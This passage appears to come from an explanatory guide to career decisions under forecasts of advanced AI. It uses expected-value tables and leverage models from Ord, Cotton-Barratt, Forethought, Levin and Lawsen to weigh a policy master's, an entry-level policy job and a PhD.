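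The AI Futures Project was wrong in the other direction, though by less. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised this figure to about 75%. That is a good record for a scenario many people considered extreme.

This history gives the student a reason to discount forecasts that look slow, but eighteen months of results can't test a claim about 2040. The results also mostly concern what AI can do. The cautious forecasters did well on its wider effects, since most correctly expected no large change in GDP or employment by now. If the student defines arrival by effects on the world, as Ord partly does, she should give more weight to the record on those effects.

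She also shouldn't treat the November forecasts as independent. Most of them respond to the same METR report, and the forecasters talk to one another. Cotra thanks Greenblatt for help with modelling and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments, and Tadepalli's criticisms also use Greenblatt's model. Dissenters outside this circle include the futurist Ramez Naam, whose *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) made a sceptical case about self-improving AI six weeks before METR published its report.

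A sensible compromise is to choose a few forecasters who reason differently, restate their forecasts so that they refer to the same event, and take a weighted average. If one gives 50% to arrival before 2028 and another gives 10%, equal weights produce 30%. The weights are a judgement too, but using only one forecast gives the other a weight of zero, which is a much stronger judgement. Some decision rules avoid single probabilities, but it is worth checking first whether the disagreement changes which career the table favours.

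### A column for a slowdown

Lifland and colleagues want the leading companies to pause or substantially slow development, and want an international agreement to follow. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, has also called for a pause. If governments or companies slowed development in these ways, advanced AI would arrive later than the November forecasts suggest, so anyone who copies those forecasts into a table is assuming no such slowdown.

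The student can make this correction by guessing how likely a slowdown is. Suppose she thinks AI has a 65% chance of arriving before 2028 if there is no slowdown and a 10% chance if there is one, and she puts the chance of a slowdown at 30%. Her overall probability is 0.7 × 65% + 0.3 × 10% = 48.5%. The two questions are connected. Governments are more likely to act when AI is visibly improving fast, so a slowdown is most likely in the cases where AI would otherwise have come early.

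Whether a slowdown also needs its own column depends on the payoffs. If the student only cares how many years she has, she can account for it in the probabilities, as above. But AI might come late because of a treaty or because researchers ran into technical limits, and a public policy degree could be worth much more in the first case. It could also be worth less if governments negotiate the treaty before she graduates.

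She can test whether the extra column would matter before filling it in carefully. In the two-by-two example at even odds, she could move 15 points from "later" into a new column for a slowdown and assume the worst case for studying first, a payoff of zero in that column. Studying first would still have an expected payoff of 0.35 × 50 = 17.5. Starting now gets 2.5 from the "soon" column and 0.7 from the "later" one, so it would need a payoff of more than 95 in a slowdown to beat studying first. That is nearly twice the largest payoff in the table, so she can leave the column out unless she thinks being in a job during a slowdown would be that valuable.

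### What the November revision changes

The inputs to a table can change several times during one application season. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had hardly changed, and Kokotajlo gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November, all the team's forecasters thought one would probably arrive in 2027.

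If the student has good reason to expect the next revision to move the dates earlier still, her probabilities should already reflect that reason, without a further adjustment to anticipate the revision. Forecasts can also move later. Ord notes that Kokotajlo's timelines lengthened after 2023, before the recent revisions shortened them.

In early 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that AI would match top experts by January 2029. The November update gives a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass them by January 2028. These events are similar but not identical. The later figure is also a team's estimate and assumes no major slowdown, an assumption that may explain some of the difference.

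Suppose the student uses each of these figures as the probability of "AI soon" in the two-by-two example.

| Forecast used | Chance of "soon" | Start now | Study first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | 28% | 2.8 | 36.0 |
| November update, low end | 35% | 3.1 | 32.5 |
| November update, high end | 65% | 4.0 | 17.5 |

Studying first is the better choice under every forecast, because none is close to the break-even value of 91%. With these payoffs, the student can choose without settling the argument about METR's report.

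The argument matters much more for a project that takes five years to produce results, such as Ord's book. She needs the chance that advanced AI arrives within five years, but the headline figure from November covers only the next thirteen months. One way to extend it is to use Kokotajlo's earlier distribution, which put about half of the probability left after the current presidential term in the four years of the next one. If half of what remains after 2027 falls in the following four years, the low end of the November range becomes 67.5% by the end of 2031 and the high end 82.5%. For Kokotajlo's early-2026 view, a median in 2030 suggests roughly 55% within five years.

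| Forecast used | Five-year delay discount | How many times more valuable the project must be |
|---|---|---|
| Ord | 20% | 1.25 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | About 55% | 2.2 |
| November update, low end | 67.5% | 3.1 |
| November update, high end | 82.5% | 5.7 |

A book three times as valuable as the alternative easily passes Ord's test and Kokotajlo's early-2026 test, roughly breaks even at the low end of the November range, and fails badly at the high end.

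The longer window also makes the two-by-two result somewhat less secure. If "soon" means within five years and the student gives it a probability of 82.5%, studying first is worth 8.75 and starting now about 4.5. Studying first is still the better choice, but only if its payoff in the "later" column is above about 26, whereas at even odds it only has to be above 7.

A possible slowdown changes the book's prospects almost as much as the choice of forecaster does. With a 30% chance of a slowdown that pushes arrival beyond 2031, the discount at the high end falls from 82.5% to about 58%, and the book has to be 2.4 times as valuable as the alternative rather than 5.7 times. A pause of a few months would barely change either number.

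## In which scenario does a year of work count for most?

The delay discount gives work its full value if it is finished before AI arrives, whether AI arrives in 2028 or 2040. That is probably a mistake for someone who wants to reduce the risks from AI. Ord points out in the Forethought essay that AI safety and governance will probably be less neglected later. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the chance that AI arrives before the work is finished.

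A year of policy work before advanced AI arrives may achieve much more, or much less, if the arrival is in 2028 rather than 2040. The student needs some idea of how much a year would achieve in each scenario before she can put both in one table. Someone who only wants a secure income can skip this step, because a salary doesn't depend on how neglected AI safety is.

### What to do early and what to leave for later

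Ord wrote about this in 2014 for the Global Priorities Project, a research group in Oxford. He asked which kinds of work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) people should do early.

Ord gave one reason to wait, which he called *nearsightedness*. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, then learn that another risk was more serious, that regulation would have done more, or that ordinary AI research would have solved the problem anyway. He thought it quite plausible that research on a specific risk was worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later.

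Against this he set four reasons to start early:

- *Course setting* is working out whether a group is heading in the right direction. The earlier it changes course, the less effort it wastes.
- *Self-improvement* is any lasting gain in ability. It covers career capital, such as a university degree, and also gains in how well an organisation runs.
- *Growth* is work that produces more work. An hour spent building a movement early on might lead to a hundred hours of other people's labour.
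- *Serial depth* is the number of steps that have to happen in order. Builders can't start the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth, and some research may be similar. Ord was least certain about this one, because he didn't know how many years ahead such research has to begin.

He thought labour spent on growth or course setting could be worth ten times as much as other work. So he recommended spending about a decade mostly on general preparation and doing more of the specialist research afterwards.

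That advice assumed a long wait. Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, then 26 years away. For a group of leading researchers it was 2050. His own median for transformative AI is now 2038, only 12 years away. The two forecasts are for somewhat different events, but the shorter wait clearly weakens the argument on both sides, because people can see the threat better and early investments have less time to grow. In Ord's example, money left in a bank or the stock market takes two or three decades to grow enough to pay for twice as much labour.

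Growth has sometimes been much faster than that. In *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, a 2026 interview by 80,000 Hours, Ord remembers having to ask Allan Dafoe about ten years earlier what "AI governance" meant. Hundreds of people now work in the field, and governments compete for their advice. This supports the 2014 recommendation only weakly, because Ord's example is a field that succeeded, and people rarely tell stories about fields that never attracted anybody.

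The student's master's degree is self-improvement in Ord's sense, while the job is closer to direct work. His list gives reasons why the date matters to her choice, but she can't use it to work out how much the date matters.

### Dividing by everyone else's effort

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned some of these considerations into a formula. It starts from a problem whose difficulty nobody knows, even roughly. The solution might take ten researcher-years or ten thousand. If each tenfold range is equally likely to contain the answer, going from 10 researcher-years to 100 adds as much to the chance of success as going from 100 to 1,000. The chance then rises with the logarithm of total effort, *r*:

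chance of success = *a* + *k* × ln(*r*),

where *a* and *k* are constants. The value of one more unit of effort is the slope of this curve, *k*/*r*. An extra researcher-year is therefore worth ten times as much when the total will be 100 as when it will be 1,000.

Two adjustments give the value of working on a scenario today. The first is the probability *p* that the scenario happens. The second is the relevance *n* of work done now, which allows for nearsightedness. The value of a unit of work is then proportional to *p* × *n*/*r*, and the comparison between early and late scenarios is

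value of early work / value of late work = (*p* early / *p* late) × (*n* early / *n* late) × (*r* late / *r* early).

The last ratio is inverted because more total effort makes each unit less valuable. The constant *k* drops out if the two problems are about equally uncertain in difficulty. Cotton-Barratt thought this assumption was safe enough, because the correction is at most a factor of two even if the difficulty of one problem spans six powers of ten and the other only three.

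In 2015, Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. "Soon" meant within twenty years, and "later" meant the fifty years after that.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | Eight estimates from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of present work, soon to later | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total effort by arrival, later to soon | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
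| Effort up to 2015, later to soon | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. On these numbers, an extra unit of work on the early scenario was worth about three times as much as one on the late scenario, even though these researchers mostly thought a late arrival was four or five times as likely. Most of the early scenario's advantage comes from the tenfold difference in total effort.

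The calculation assumes that work today has no effect on how much other people do later. That contradicts Ord's point about growth, so Cotton-Barratt built a second model with the opposite assumption. In this model, work leads to more work, and the total grows exponentially. Someone who raises the total so far by 1% leaves it 1% higher at every later date. On a logarithmic curve, an extra 1% adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the total is large or small, so the gain doesn't depend on the arrival date. It depends on how easily one person can raise the total by 1%, and therefore on how much work people have already done. The ratio becomes the probability ratio times the ratio of past effort, 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. On this model, work on the late scenario is worth about one and a half times as much as work on the early one.

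Cotton-Barratt designed the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie somewhere between them. That range includes a tie.

### How fragile the answer is

Swapping one researcher's estimate for another's can reverse the result. With the lowest estimate of the effort ratio, 1.4, the first model gives 0.46 instead of 3.3, so late work counts for more. With the highest estimate of past effort, 10, the growth model gives 2.2, so early work counts for more. Multiplying all the lowest estimates in the first model gives 0.12 and multiplying all the highest gives 153, although no single researcher may have held either set of estimates. Cotton-Barratt warned about this and was reluctant to take the outputs at face value.

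The result also depends on the assumption that the chance of success rises with the logarithm of effort. If it rose with the square root instead, a tenfold difference in total effort would make early work only about 3.2 times as valuable per unit. The medians would then give 0.22 × 1.5 × 3.2, or about 1.

The inputs also date from 2015, when "soon" meant by 2035. Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 put a 63% chance on advanced AI arriving before the next US presidential term ends in January 2033. That makes the probability ratio at least 63/37, or 1.7, the same as the highest of the eight estimates in 2015. Updating only this ratio in the old formula would be a mistake, because far more people work on AI safety now, which changes the effort ratio too, and more than half of the early period is over.

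The formula is still useful for separating probability from leverage. The 3.3 includes the probability of each scenario, which the student's table already has in its columns, so she needs only the other two ratios. Using the 2015 medians, their product is 1.5 × 10 = 15.

She can try this in the two-by-two example. Suppose its payoffs measure only how much work a person gets done, and work in the "soon" column has leverage *L*. Starting now then pays 5*L* if AI comes soon. It has the higher expected value when

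*p* × 5*L* > (1 − *p*) × 48,

where *p* is the chance that AI comes soon. At even odds, *L* has to exceed 9.6. At 65%, the high end of the November forecast for arrival before 2028, it has to exceed 5.2, and at 82.5%, the matching five-year figure, only 2.0.

Leverage could change the answer in the two-by-two example, although none of the forecasts in the last section did. If the 2015 figure of 15 still held, starting now would be the better choice even if the two scenarios were equally likely. But the freshman's "units of impact" may already include leverage, in which case multiplying them by *L* would count it twice.

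### The case for planning around an early arrival

In his reply to Ord's essay, Greenblatt agreed that people should spread their probabilities across a wide range of arrival dates, but he still thought most people should focus on short timelines. He thought early arrival was likely enough to be worth preparing for, and that work would make more difference in that case.

One reason was neglect, as in Cotton-Barratt's formula. Another was that people can aim their work more accurately when less will have changed by the time it matters. Ord's essay supports this by describing how much can change in nine years. Large language models didn't exist nine years before he wrote it, and there could be different leading companies, a different president and mass unemployment nine years after. Greenblatt also expected people to think more clearly about concrete events in the near future than about distant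 ones.

His remaining reason was that early arrival is more dangerous, and he believes most efforts to reduce risk achieve more in dangerous worlds. This holds only up to a point. If the chance of success follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve, effort does little when success is nearly certain or nearly impossible. The same small effort raises a 50% chance of success about 2.8 times as much as a 90% chance, and about five times as much as a 5% chance. Someone who thinks an early arrival would almost certainly end in disaster could reasonably concentrate on later ones, where the outcome is still in doubt.

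Greenblatt claims that work aimed at an early arrival remains fairly useful if AI comes late. In the two-by-two example, such transfer would raise the late-arrival payoff for starting now above 2. At even odds, transfer alone would favor starting now only if that payoff exceeded 45, which is nearly as much as someone who had studied would achieve. With leverage as well, a smaller payoff can be enough. At a 65% chance of early arrival, with a leverage of 3 and a late payoff of 25, starting now is worth 18.5 and studying first 17.5.

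Some kinds of work probably transfer better than others. If the student takes the policy job, what she learns about how a bill gets written will be as useful in 2036 as in 2028, but her contacts in the current administration may not be. One reader of Greenblatt's reply doubted that preparing for early arrival does little harm if AI comes late, because AI companies have used the possibility of early arrival to justify building more capable systems.

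### What the work is supposed to save

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, published in January 2026, before Greenblatt's reply, complicates the comparison. It considers three dates for the full automation of AI research: 2027, 2035 and 2045. It also separates the benefit of reducing the chance that AI takes control from humanity from the benefit of improving the future if it doesn't, for example by making it harder for a small group to seize power with AI's help.

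The value of preventing a takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without one. Most arguments about leverage leave out the second factor. If advanced AI arrived in 2027 and avoiding a takeover would probably still lead to a dictatorship, avoiding it would be worth less than in a scenario with better prospects.

Two researchers, identified in the note as Mia and Will, estimated how good the future would be for each date if AI did not take over. Each multiplied four probabilities: that power doesn't end up with fewer than twenty people, that no other catastrophe occurs, that enough people with good values have influence, and that these people then avoid serious mistakes in working out and acting on their values.

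| Full automation of AI research by | Mia | Will |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Will's numbers are much lower than Mia's, mostly because he is more pessimistic about values. That hardly affects the comparison, which depends only on the ratios within each column. Forethought concludes that the future is worth about 30–50% more if advanced AI arrives in 2035 than in 2027, and 55–90% more than if it arrives in 2045. Early arrival does worse mainly because a few people are more likely to seize power, and late arrival mainly because China and other authoritarian states are likely to have more influence.

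The 90% looks too high. Mia's four probabilities for 2045 are 75%, 95%, 55% and 40%, which multiply to 0.157. If we use 0.157 instead of 0.14, her gap between 2035 and 2045 is about 75%.

On these estimates, someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should focus on the 2027 scenario only if she could cut risk by at least 1.3 to 1.5 points in it. Forethought thinks well-informed researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet that threshold. Funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, when few projects are ready and there is too little time to train new people. By 2035, funders might also be able to pay for large numbers of AI researchers. So direct workers should lean towards the early end of a two-to-ten-year range, and funders towards the late end.

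For people who want to improve the future after advanced AI arrives, the calculation gives more weight to later arrival dates. Their work only matters if humanity keeps control, which Forethought thinks is more likely when there is more time to prepare. Forethought tentatively recommends that they plan for advanced AI to arrive in ten years or more.

These percentages are small next to the other uncertainties. The 2015 estimates of total effort alone varied by a factor of about twenty, so a 30% difference in the value of the future does little to determine which scenario ranks first. Mia and Will say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put the early scenario first. The idea of multiplying by the value of what the work saves is more useful than their numbers.

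Greenblatt and Forethought mostly agree about direct work against takeover. They disagree mainly about work aimed at a better future. The counterargument Greenblatt finds most sympathetic is that much of the work should have this aim, and that such work has more leverage if AI comes late. He doesn't currently accept either claim but is very unsure. A public policy graduate could end up doing either kind of work. Helping to write emergency rules for AI companies would mostly reduce takeover risk, while designing safeguards against a coup would mostly improve what comes afterwards.

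### The graduate and the senior official

Forethought's advice for direct workers applies to people who already know the field. The student doesn't, and she may be much more useful later. In the 80,000 Hours interview with Qureshi, Todd compared a new graduate with someone who has reached a very influential position after ten years in government, and said the second person might be 10 or even 100 times better able to help. Todd concluded that younger people should generally plan for somewhat later scenarios, while established people can focus on the early ones because they have less career capital left to gain.

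The best year to aim for is the one in which a person's ability multiplied by their leverage is highest. This product peaks when ability is growing by the same percentage each year as leverage is shrinking. A tenfold gain in ability over ten years is growth of 26% a year, and a hundredfold gain is 58%. Todd describes the best year as the point where rising ability crosses falling leverage, which isn't quite right if taken literally, because the two have no common scale and can't cross.

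A commenter who thought Lawsen's post on PhDs understated the urgency estimated that a year of labour now is worth 3 to 10 times as much as a year of labour in ten years' time. The commenter guessed that the AI safety community was growing by at least 40% a year and would still be growing by 10–20% or more when the danger arrived, so work that helps it grow would be worth more the earlier it happens. Lawsen replied that some effects favour later work. People working just before AGI will have a much better idea of what it looks like, and experienced research leaders may become more valuable as a field fills up with juniors who need direction.

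If the student were sure of becoming ten times as effective, a year of her work in 2036 would be worth between 1 and 3.3 times a year of her work now. At a hundred times as effective, it would be worth at least 10 times as much. But Todd's official succeeded, and most people who enter government never become very influential. Suppose the student has a one in five chance of becoming 30 times as effective and otherwise becomes 3 times as effective. On average, she would become 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 3 = 8.4 times as effective, so a year of her work in 2036 would be worth between 0.8 and 2.8 times a year now. She also has to multiply that range by the chance that AI hasn't arrived by 2036.

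The argument from career stage is strong for someone with a good chance of reaching a senior position, but fairly weak otherwise. It also doesn't specifically favor getting a degree, because the official in Todd's example gained influence by working in government for ten years, and someone who takes the entry-level policy job starts that work two years sooner.

As a compromise, Todd suggests planning for a scenario slightly later than the shortest one. He doesn't think most people should act as if only the next three years matter.

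### Does everyone have to hedge?

Ord wants governments and the AI safety community to make sure that somebody is preparing for each plausible date. That leaves individuals free to specialise, which he thinks is usually better than each person preparing a little for every date. In his view, people who are well placed to achieve something now should carry on, and people with a rare chance to build an institution or rise to a position of influence shouldn't give it up because AI might arrive first.

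Cotton-Barratt's formula helps explain why. Extra work on a scenario is worth less as the total grows, but one person hardly changes the total. If a person's first year is worth more in the early scenario, their fifth year probably is too, so they gain little by splitting their time between scenarios and may lose the benefits of specialising. When thousands of people choose the same scenario, they do change the total, and the next person may be more useful working on another.

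The commenter who answered Lawsen also gave an illustration of how people might divide their effort overall. If arrival within ten years, a medium wait and a longer wait each have a probability of a third, roughly 70% of the effort might go to the first scenario and 15% to each of the others. The commenter stressed that the effects behind this split are hard to estimate.

The logarithmic model shows what would justify those numbers. If the scenarios are equally likely and the work is equally relevant in each, the best division of effort gives every scenario the same total. Suppose 100 people are working now, and people who join later will add the equivalent of 55 people to each of the two later scenarios and none to the early one. Putting 70 of the current people on the early scenario and 15 on each of the others gives every scenario a total of 70.

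If people who join the field later will add 100 or more to each of the later scenarios, the same model assigns everybody to the early scenario now. This case is plausible, since a community growing by 40% a year doubles in about two years. The result matches a common argument that people should do short-timeline work now and leave long-timeline work for later, if advanced AI hasn't arrived by then.

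But in the model, new people turn up by themselves. In practice, somebody has to recruit and train them, and that work has to start now, even though it is for the later scenarios. Forethought gives other examples of work that people can't postpone without losing something. Building an AI safety community in China will take years, and a political candidate may need to win a state office before a more influential one.

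In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord complained about people who say that everyone should only do work that could help within a year. He doubted that they had thought about, for example, someone in another profession who needs a year of training to move into AI policy. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suspected that people say this because they are exasperated by how little urgency the rest of society shows. Ord agreed that a small push towards faster work might be good, even if nobody should follow the rule literally. He thinks governments make the bigger mistake by paying too little attention to the possibility that advanced AI arrives early.

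To see how coordination could help, suppose a senior official and the student can each prepare for only one of two equally likely scenarios, and a second person preparing for the same scenario adds nothing.

| | Prepares for AI soon | Prepares for AI later |
|---|---|---|
| Senior official | 10 | 12 |
| Student | 1 | 8 |

If each of them ignores the other, both prepare for a late arrival, and they achieve 12 if AI comes late and nothing if it comes soon. If the official chooses first and the student then fills the gap, they achieve 12 if AI comes late and 1 if it comes soon. The best arrangement is for the official to prepare for an early arrival and the student for a late one, which gives 10 if AI comes late and 8 if it comes soon. The official has to accept a slightly lower payoff because the student would be much less useful if AI came soon.

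A central planner could arrange this only by knowing all four payoffs, and the real case involves thousands of people. Nobody has a good picture of what the community is doing now. In the Forethought essay, Ord thought AI safety professionals were already hedging strongly against early arrival and might even be betting on it, but he wasn't sure, because the whole range of work is hard to see. One reader disagreed, arguing that much research on problems other than alignment relies on the unstated assumption that there will be plenty of time.

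Better information could partly replace the planner. Ord addresses his advice partly to funders and career advisers, who see more of the field than any applicant does. 80,000 Hours surveys organisations about which kinds of people they most need. Todd reports that many ask for managers and other operations staff, and that communications and policy are short of people too. The student can use these answers to adjust her payoffs, but the answers will tend to favour early scenarios because they reflect current vacancies at organisations that already exist.

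## Does graduate study beat starting work now?

The policy student still has to choose between a two-year master's and a job that starts in the summer. Trevor Levin worked through almost the same choice in *Timelines to what?*, a 2026 post for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The post compares the options four times, adding a consideration each time. They tie at first, then the degree leads slightly, then by a little more, and finally the job wins easily.

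### One degree, four calculations

In Levin's example, a degree taken in 2027 and 2028 makes its holder 40% more effective in each later year through 2036, after which the rest of her résumé matters more. Her effectiveness doesn't otherwise change over time. If AI arrives at the median date, the end of 2033, getting the degree and starting work tie exactly.

With a distribution of arrival dates, the degree comes out barely ahead. An invented example shows why the change is so small. Suppose AI has a 50% chance of arriving between 2027 and 2033, with every date in that period equally likely, and a 50% chance of arriving after 2036. Someone who chose the degree loses one year of work on average if AI arrives early, and gains the equivalent of 1.2 years if it arrives late. The degree is therefore ahead by an average of a tenth of a year.

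Levin then argues that someone in policy should care about when people make the most important decisions about AI, rather than when advanced AI arrives. People have probably made some of these decisions already and will make others shortly before or after AI becomes dangerous. If humanity gets through that period, people will still have to decide what to do with the technology. Levin calls the share of these decisions that falls in each period its *decision importance*. The shares come from Ryan Greenblatt, who in conversation endorsed roughly 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. This timing is noticeably later than Greenblatt's forecasts of what AI will be able to do.

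| Period | Decision importance | Start work | Master's first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 2029–2032 | 25 | 25 | 35 |
| 2033–2036 | 20 | 20 | 28 |
| Total before 2037 | 60 | 60 | 63 |

The degree now leads by 63 to 60. The remaining 40 points fall after 2036, when both options are equally good.

The last version adds leverage, or how much difference a person can make. Levin follows Greenblatt's view that leverage is greater if AI comes early, and multiplies the weight before 2029 by 3 and the weight after 2036 by 1/3. Starting work now scores 45 + 25 + 20 = 90 before 2037, while the degree still scores 63. Levin compares starting now to arriving at a fire immediately with a weaker hose.

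The multiplier of 3 affects this result, but the multiplier of 1/3 does not, because the degree makes no difference after 2036. Levin says that both numbers may be totally wrong. They are a crude adaptation of the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey.

### How much leverage it takes

With these importance weights, starting work scores 15*m* + 45, where *m* is the multiplier on the years before 2029. The degree scores 45 times the factor by which it multiplies yearly effectiveness. To match starting work, it therefore has to raise yearly effectiveness by a fraction *m*/3.

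| Multiplier before 2029 | Start work | Master's first (40% boost) | Boost needed to tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 63 | 33% |
| 1.2 | 63 | 63 | 40% |
| 2 | 75 | 63 | 67% |
| 3 | 90 | 63 | 100% |

A multiplier of only 1.2 removes the degree's advantage, and at 3 the degree would have to double her yearly effectiveness. Even without any leverage, moving just over two points of importance from 2029–2036 to the years before 2029 produces a tie. Nobody can estimate decision importance to within two points, so the degree's lead of 63 to 60 shouldn't persuade anyone to enrol.

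The job's lead of 90 to 63 looks much safer, and it survives some changes. If the degree's benefit lasted beyond 2036, the job would still lead by 103 to 82 with Levin's multipliers, although the degree would lead by 119 to 100 without leverage. Greenblatt's reasons for the higher leverage also apply to worlds where AI comes early, and some important decisions in those worlds will still fall in 2029–2032. If a third of that period's importance comes from such worlds and is also tripled, the job leads by 107 to 86.

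The job's lead depends more on the assumption that her effectiveness doesn't change over time. An entry-level employee spends much of her first two years learning how the office works. If she achieves half as much in those years as in later ones, the job's score falls from 90 to 67.5. The degree then needs a boost of 50% to tie, close to the 40% Levin assumed. In the example, she also achieves nothing while she studies. If she achieved a fifth of what she would have in the job during that time, perhaps through a summer internship in a government office, the two options would tie at 67.5.

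So the reversal depends on the multiplier being high, which Forethought disputes, and on a new employee being useful almost immediately. The student can investigate how soon she would be useful by asking her future manager what the last person hired did in their first year.

Levin probably won't return to an unfinished master's after a four-year leave of absence, but doesn't conclude that nobody should get one. A master's is a fairly flexible investment for someone who expects advanced AI to take longer to arrive. Research aimed at a late arrival depends on guesses about what AI development will look like by then, while a policy degree should be useful under many different conditions.

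### What would a policy degree add?

The 40% is also invented, and evidence from employers suggests it is too high for some jobs and far too low for others. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) reports the hiring needs of 38 people running leading AI safety organisations. General policy experience was important for policy roles, but one to three years seemed plenty. This could include building relationships, understanding legislation, legal work and contributing to public consultations. The student could get much of this experience in the entry-level job before she would have finished the degree.

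John Teichman reached a similar conclusion after interviewing 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 for the research fellowship MATS. Many technically strong candidates for governance jobs didn't understand how government works, for example which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch. People learn much of this only by working inside an institution. Teichman did fewer interviews about governance than about technical research, so this finding rests on a small sample.

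Some government posts require a policy or law degree, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of hiring evidence compiled in April 2026. A 40% boost makes no sense for those posts, because the student can't be hired without the degree. If she wants such a post, the table needs a row for "master's, then that post". If she doesn't, the survey suggests that two years of policy work may teach her at least as much as two years of classes, which would make the boost zero or negative.

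She can find out which case applies to her before estimating any probabilities. If she collects ten advertisements for jobs she would like in 2029 and looks up the people who now hold similar jobs, she will learn more about her payoff for "master's" than she would from another forecast about AI.

### The PhD as a six-year delay

A PhD takes about three times as long as the master's, so the early arrival of advanced AI should count against it much more. Using forecasts from early 2023, Lawsen calculated in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines* that a six-year delay would preserve only 45% of a career's value, so a PhD would have to make someone about 2.2 times as effective to make up for the delay.

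A computer science PhD in the United States takes about six years. NCSES's *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*, an official table for 2024, gives a median of 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral programme and 6.8 years from the start of graduate school. Someone who meets this month's application deadlines would start in autumn 2027 and, at the median of 5.7 years, finish in spring 2033. Elsewhere a PhD can take as little as three years.

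The 2.2 figure depends on the assumption that students do no useful work, which Lawsen rejected. Lawsen cited Alex Turner's thesis and a paper Collin Burns wrote by the second year of a PhD as research that clearly has some value. But the first year or two of an American programme often consists largely of classes, so a PhD isn't quite like an ordinary job.

This objection can go into the calculation. Let *S* be the chance that AI hasn't arrived after six years, and *s* the useful work a student does as a share of what she would have done in a job. If the chance of arrival is the same every year and the career is long, the PhD has to multiply her later effectiveness by

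1 + (1 − *s*)(1 − *S*)/*S*.

When *s* is zero, this is 1/*S*, which gives Lawsen's 2.2. The table below applies the formula to that forecast and to more recent ones. Ord's figure is an interpolation between his published probabilities, and the last two rows extend the November forecasts one year beyond the earlier extension.

| Forecast | Chance AI has not arrived after six years | Student produces nothing | Half as much as in a job | Four fifths as much |
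|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, early 2023 | 45% | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Ord, early 2026 | About 70% | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | 37% | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| November 2026 update, low end | 27% | 3.7 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| November 2026 update, high end | 15% | 6.7 | 3.8 | 2.1 |

The forecasters predicted dates for different events, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. How much a student produces while studying, shown in the columns, matters about as much as the forecast. On Kokotajlo's forecast, a student who produces nothing needs to become 2.7 times as effective to break even, while one who produces four fifths as much as she would in a job needs to become only 1.3 times as effective. A student who did as much useful research as she would have in a job would lose nothing by enrolling, however soon advanced AI arrived.

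In AI safety research, how much a student gets done may depend on when advanced AI arrives. Lawsen noted that AI is more likely to come soon if today's methods lead directly to AGI, and the most advanced models are harder to study at a university than at an AI company. A student might therefore do half as much useful work as an employee if AI comes soon and nearly as much if it comes late. Using the same *s* in both columns would then make the PhD look better than it is.

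*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by someone who left a German doctoral programme in technical AI safety, makes the same complaint about computing power and access to unreleased models. In a reply to a reader, though, the author called computing power a medium-sized problem. Academics can often show that an idea works on a small model, but someone with more computing power then has to like it enough to test it at scale. Projects such as testing models for dangerous abilities or studying their internal workings are less affected.

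### Does a shorter forecast raise the bar?

Lawsen also argued that the choice depends much more on personal fit. PhDs differ in how much direction and support the supervisor gives, how closely the research group works together, and how many classes there are, and not all students like the same arrangement. If these differences can make a PhD several times better or worse for a particular person, they will often matter more than a change in the forecast.

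Tristan Cook, replying to the post, agreed with its points about personal fit and about not treating a median forecast as a deadline, but didn't think its title followed from them. Cook argued that most forecasts had become shorter, so the ideal number of people doing PhDs had probably fallen, and suggested thinking of this as a higher bar for personal fit. Lawsen replied that different timelines don't change the value of the options very much, and that centrally deciding how many people should do each thing usually isn't a sensible way to allocate talent. Lawsen acknowledged not having argued for the claim about central allocation.

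Cook's conclusion holds even without a central planner, because the gain in effectiveness needed to justify a PhD also rises for each individual. In the table, someone who would do half as much research while a student needed a PhD to make her at least 1.6 times as effective under the 2023 forecast, and needs 2.4 times at the low end of the November forecast. If a PhD would double her effectiveness, she should have enrolled under the first forecast but should take the job under the second. The change doesn't affect her decision if a PhD would make her five times as effective, in which case she should enrol, or only 1.2 times as effective, in which case she should take the job. So Lawsen is right about people for whom a PhD is an excellent or terrible fit, and Cook is right about those in between.

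Benjamin Todd, who also replied in 2023, added that a small change in forecasts, such as moving the median from 25 years to 20, wouldn't affect the decision much, but the probability of advanced AI arriving within ten years could affect it a lot. Most of the recent changes in forecasts have been to that probability.

Ord's forecast gives a lower bar than Metaculus's did in 2023. So someone who trusts Ord and someone who trusts the November update could reach opposite conclusions about the same PhD offer, even if they agree on what the degree would do for them.

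### Who finishes

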